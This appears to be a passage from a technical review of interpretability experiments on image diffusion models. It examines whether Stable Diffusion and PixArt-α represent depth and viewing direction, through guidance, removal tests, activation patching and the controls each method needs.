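The gradient is the direction in which changing the noisy latent increases the mismatch fastest. The sampler removes the predicted noise from the latent, so adding the gradient to the predicted noise pushes the latent in the opposite direction, which reduces the mismatch. The factor $s_t$ sets the strength of this push.

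Bansal and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to make Stable Diffusion generate a hound inside a given outline, on snow, under water or as an oil painting. They used an object detector to place objects inside chosen boxes. They judged these results by eye and didn't try a depth estimator. They had to repeat each denoising step up to ten times, adding fresh noise in between, to keep the pictures realistic. *Guiding Diffusion with Deep Geometric Moments* (2025) builds on the same method and guides Stable Diffusion 1.5 with features from networks such as an image classifier.

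This kind of steering can work even if the generator has no variable for the property being steered. The gradient exists whenever the output varies smoothly with the latent, so one could steer a picture's average redness in the same way. The generator does need to be able to produce a realistic hound in many positions, or the result would be a blurred hound shape. But that ability could be spread over the whole network, with no part corresponding to position or depth.

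*Readout Guidance* (2023) took the gradient from a readout of the model's own activations. It trained small networks to predict depth, human pose or edges at every denoising step, using up to about 8,500 photographs and labels from off-the-shelf estimators, including MiDaS for depth. During generation, it compared the readout with a target and followed the gradient back through the generator. The paper shows depth control only in examples, but it measures pose control. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of body joints within a strict distance of the target rose from 0.5 to 19.9 per cent, compared with 42.3 per cent for ControlNet, a separately trained add-on.

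The same method worked on edges, which are plainly features of the picture, so the success of such steering on depth is not evidence of a three-dimensional model. *Readout Guidance* also shows that when the steering is too strong, the pictures still match the requested pose but become cartoonish or surreal, with little texture. A score that measures only the match with the target would not reflect this loss of realism, and Chen and colleagues report no score for the realism of their edited pictures.

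Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, used depth readouts to try to make the depth in generated pictures more plausible without choosing a depth map in advance. They fitted two small nonlinear networks to a diffusion model's activations, a stronger one that used five blocks of layers and a weaker one that used a single block. They then steered generation so that the weaker readout agreed with the stronger. In a second method, they used a separate diffusion model, trained on depth maps, to push the stronger readout toward realistic depth.

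The score measures how far the statistics of the pictures' estimated depth maps are from those of real photographs, so lower is better. On bedrooms, unguided pictures scored 15.71. Guidance from agreement between the readouts lowered this to 15.27, guidance from an outside depth-trained model lowered it to 14.18, and using both lowered it to 13.93. Most of the gain therefore came from what that model had learned about depth maps. On churches, using both lowered the score only from 17.69 to 17.31. Chen and colleagues point out that this guidance, unlike their own edits, cannot impose a chosen depth map.

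Another difference favours Chen and colleagues. In all three guidance methods, the gradient passes through the generator, so it identifies whatever change in the latent would have the desired effect on the picture or the readout. Chen and colleagues' gradient stops at the probe, so they changed the activations only to alter the probe's prediction, without using any information about how later layers would respond. The edits could easily have had no effect on the picture, so their success is a real finding.

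### Taking a property away

Adding new depth information shows that the generator can respond to it, but not that the generator relies on such information in normal operation. Researchers can test reliance by removing a property and checking whether the model performs worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. They found that how well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how important the property was for the task.

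For a single linear probe with weights $w$, the simplest removal subtracts the part of the activations that the probe can read:

$$a' = a - \frac{w^\top a}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For the activations 2, −1 and 0.5 and the same weights, this gives about 1.59, −1.10 and −0.53, and the probe predicts 0. It would predict 0 at every other position too, so it could no longer distinguish near from far. Another probe might, if the network also records depth along other directions.

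Chen and colleagues did not run a removal test. In such a test, they would subtract the depth directions at the early steps and compare the pictures with those made after subtracting equally large random parts of the activations. If the pictures made without the depth directions kept their perspective and overlaps, the generator would be getting its layout from somewhere else.

Ding ran an experiment that changed the activations for viewing direction in PixArt-α. In the two-sphere scenes, a plane spanned by two directions in the activations tracks the viewing direction and first becomes prominent at block 6 of the network's 28 blocks of layers. Ding replaced the activations' coordinates in this plane with their average, only in the small squares at the centres of the spheres, and then decoded the viewing direction at later blocks. For comparison, Ding removed other directions, including the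 six strongest outside the plane, which together account for slightly more of the variance than the plane does.

| What Ding removed at block 6 | Share of variance removed | Error at next block (degrees) | Error at last block (degrees) | Change in predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 6.7 | 7.1 | 0 |
| The direction plane | 31% | 36.6 | 13.1 | 3.75 |
| Two strongest other directions | 16% | 8.3 | 8.0 | 8.91 |
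| Six strongest other directions | 34% | 8.8 | 8.2 | 14.28 |
| A random plane | 0.2% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.68 |

The 2023 experiment lacked these controls. Removing the six strongest other directions disturbed the model's output almost four times as much as removing the plane, but barely affected the decoding of direction. The large error at the next block must therefore come from removing the plane in particular, not from the amount Ding removed.

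Ding concludes that direction information in later blocks passes largely through the plane. "Largely" may be too strong, because the error was back down to 13 degrees by the last block. Ding edited only the small squares, so the floor, the shadows and the rest of each sphere still carried evidence about the camera, which attention could bring back. Ding also fitted the decoders on unedited activations. A decoder refitted after the edit might have found more direction information at the next block than the error of 37 degrees suggests.

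Ding also tried to write a new direction into the plane by shifting its coordinates to those of the opposite view. At the next block, the decoded angles were about 90 degrees from both the old direction and the new one, and in later blocks they drifted back toward the old one. An equally large shift in a random plane raised the error at the next block to 27 degrees, so some of the disruption came from moving the activations to unusual values.

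### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Unusual activations can also make an intervention look better than it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an illusion in activation patching, a method in which researchers copy part of one example's activations into another. The output can change as expected even if the copied part doesn't normally carry the information. This can happen when that part combines two directions. One is correlated with the property but has no effect on the output, and the other is normally dormant but would affect the output if activated.

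For example, suppose two of a generator's activations are (1, 0) for far scenes and (−1, 0) for near ones. No later layer uses the first activation. Raising the second would cause a later layer to make the scene look farther away, but it is always 0, so the generator gets its depth from some other part of the network.

The researcher now copies only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which both activations rise together. The far scene's average along the diagonal is 0.5 and the near scene's is −0.5, so the patch adds 1 to both activations of the near scene, which become (0, 1). The second activation is on for the first time, and the near scene now looks far. The diagonal predicts depth, and patching along it changes depth, yet the generator never uses it to make ordinary pictures. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that the same thing can happen with larger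 sets of directions.

This risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because changing it has the desired effect, since their search may then find a dormant route. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues fitted their probes only to decode, so a dormant direction would have to push the picture the right way by luck, and keep doing so across layers, steps and hundreds of scenes. That is unlikely, though Adam tends to move every activation equally far, which spreads the edit into quiet directions. The researchers could check by comparing the edited activations with the range found in unedited pictures. If the layout moved only when the activations left that range, the result would be weak evidence about normal generation.

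### Asking for another view

Besides the removal test, which concerns the network's internal calculations, Ding tested whether the direction plane controls the finished picture. Ding ran PixArt-α's sampler backwards from a rendered scene to get a noisy latent, then generated the scene again while holding the plane's coordinates at values for a view turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Ding applied this edit to blocks 2 to 12 at every step, then measured the resulting view by finding the most similar render of the same scene, for which the direction was known.

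The sampler could reproduce only 8 of the 16 renders faithfully without any edit, and Ding excluded the rest. The edit turned the view of those eight by at most 7 degrees, with an average of 1.9 degrees when the target was 90 and 1.0 when it was 180. It did change the spheres' material, the shadows and the ground's texture.

The relative size of the spheres gives a second measurement. In the true renders, a 90-degree turn typically reduced the ratio of the blue sphere's area to the red sphere's to about 39 per cent of its original value. In the edited pictures, the ratio rose by about 7 per cent, and it fell, as it should have, in only three of the eight.

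Ding then tried guidance, with a gradient from the readout at block 6. At high strength the readout came within 10 degrees of the target, but the viewpoint stayed the same and only the spheres' colour changed. Recolouring the spheres was an easier way to bring the readout close to the target than moving the camera. The readout used only the squares on the spheres, so the gradient was concentrated there. The spheres filled 5 per cent of the latent but received 42 per cent of the gradient, 14 times as much per unit of area as the floor and background.

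This result shows why an intervention shouldn't be scored by the same readout that guided it. Chen and colleagues avoided that mistake by measuring the finished pictures with separate networks. The result also shows that a property can be decodable, and can affect later layers, without controlling the picture.

Ding's result does not show that depth edits must also fail. Chen and colleagues changed every position in the grid, while Ding changed only the spheres and left the floor, which still indicated the old view. Viewing direction is also harder to change than depth, because turning the camera alters everything in the scene at once. Ding's sample was small, with eight renders of two spheres in one model. A closer comparison would edit the whole grid in PixArt-α, or only a small patch of the depth map in Stable Diffusion.

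### Layout or scene

Findings described as "causal" differ considerably in strength. Some show only that later layers use certain information. Ding's removal test shows this for viewing direction in PixArt-α, at least as far as the next few blocks, and Chen and colleagues' edits show it for whatever their probes decode.

Controlling the picture's layout is a stronger property, which the direction plane did not have. The 2023 edits did move objects and surfaces toward chosen places. This remains the best evidence that the activations help determine layout in Stable Diffusion, and it is enough to reject the idea that the probes picked up a mere by-product.

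Controlling a three-dimensional scene would be stronger evidence still. If a generator computes its picture from a description of space, changing one quantity in that description should also cause changes that nobody requested. For example, the car that is 1.5 metres tall and 7.5 metres away appears 100 pixels tall, with its tyres 100 pixels below the horizon. If its distance is changed to 15 metres, it should appear 50 pixels tall, with its tyres 50 pixels below the horizon. A cyclist at 10 metres who was behind the car should now be in front and hide part of it, and the car's shadow should move and shrink. A generator that only arranges picture content would not be expected to make these changes together.

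Chen and colleagues came closest to this test in a small experiment. They copied a salient object's depth map to another place in the scene's depth map and ran the intervention, and a second object appeared there in the picture. As they increased the copy's depth in steps, the new object looked farther away. In one example it also became smaller.

Unfortunately, the researchers had requested the change in size by scaling the distant object down by hand in the target map, so that the map would follow the rules of perspective. They present only examples and no scores because of this manual work. In two of the examples the distant object also became blurred, which they had not requested. This is mild evidence that the generator adds appropriate effects of depth, but blur and distance occur together in so many photographs that a generator could have learned to pair them without any model of space.

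Any complete depth map has this problem when used as a target, because its outlines already fix each object's size and position, and which of two overlapping objects is in front. The generator only has to supply the shadows, lighting, texture and focus, and Chen and colleagues scored none of these.

A sharper test would leave out the manual scaling. The researcher would increase the added object's depth in the target map, keep its outline at the original size, and measure the object in the finished picture. To rule out damage from the edit, the researcher would take the same measurements after random edits of equal size. If the object stayed the same size, either view could be right, since it might be a larger object farther away. But if objects regularly shrank in proportion to their new distance even though the target outline had not, and their shadows shrank too, the critic could no longer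 explain the result by saying that the edit had moved picture content and the measured depth had moved with it.
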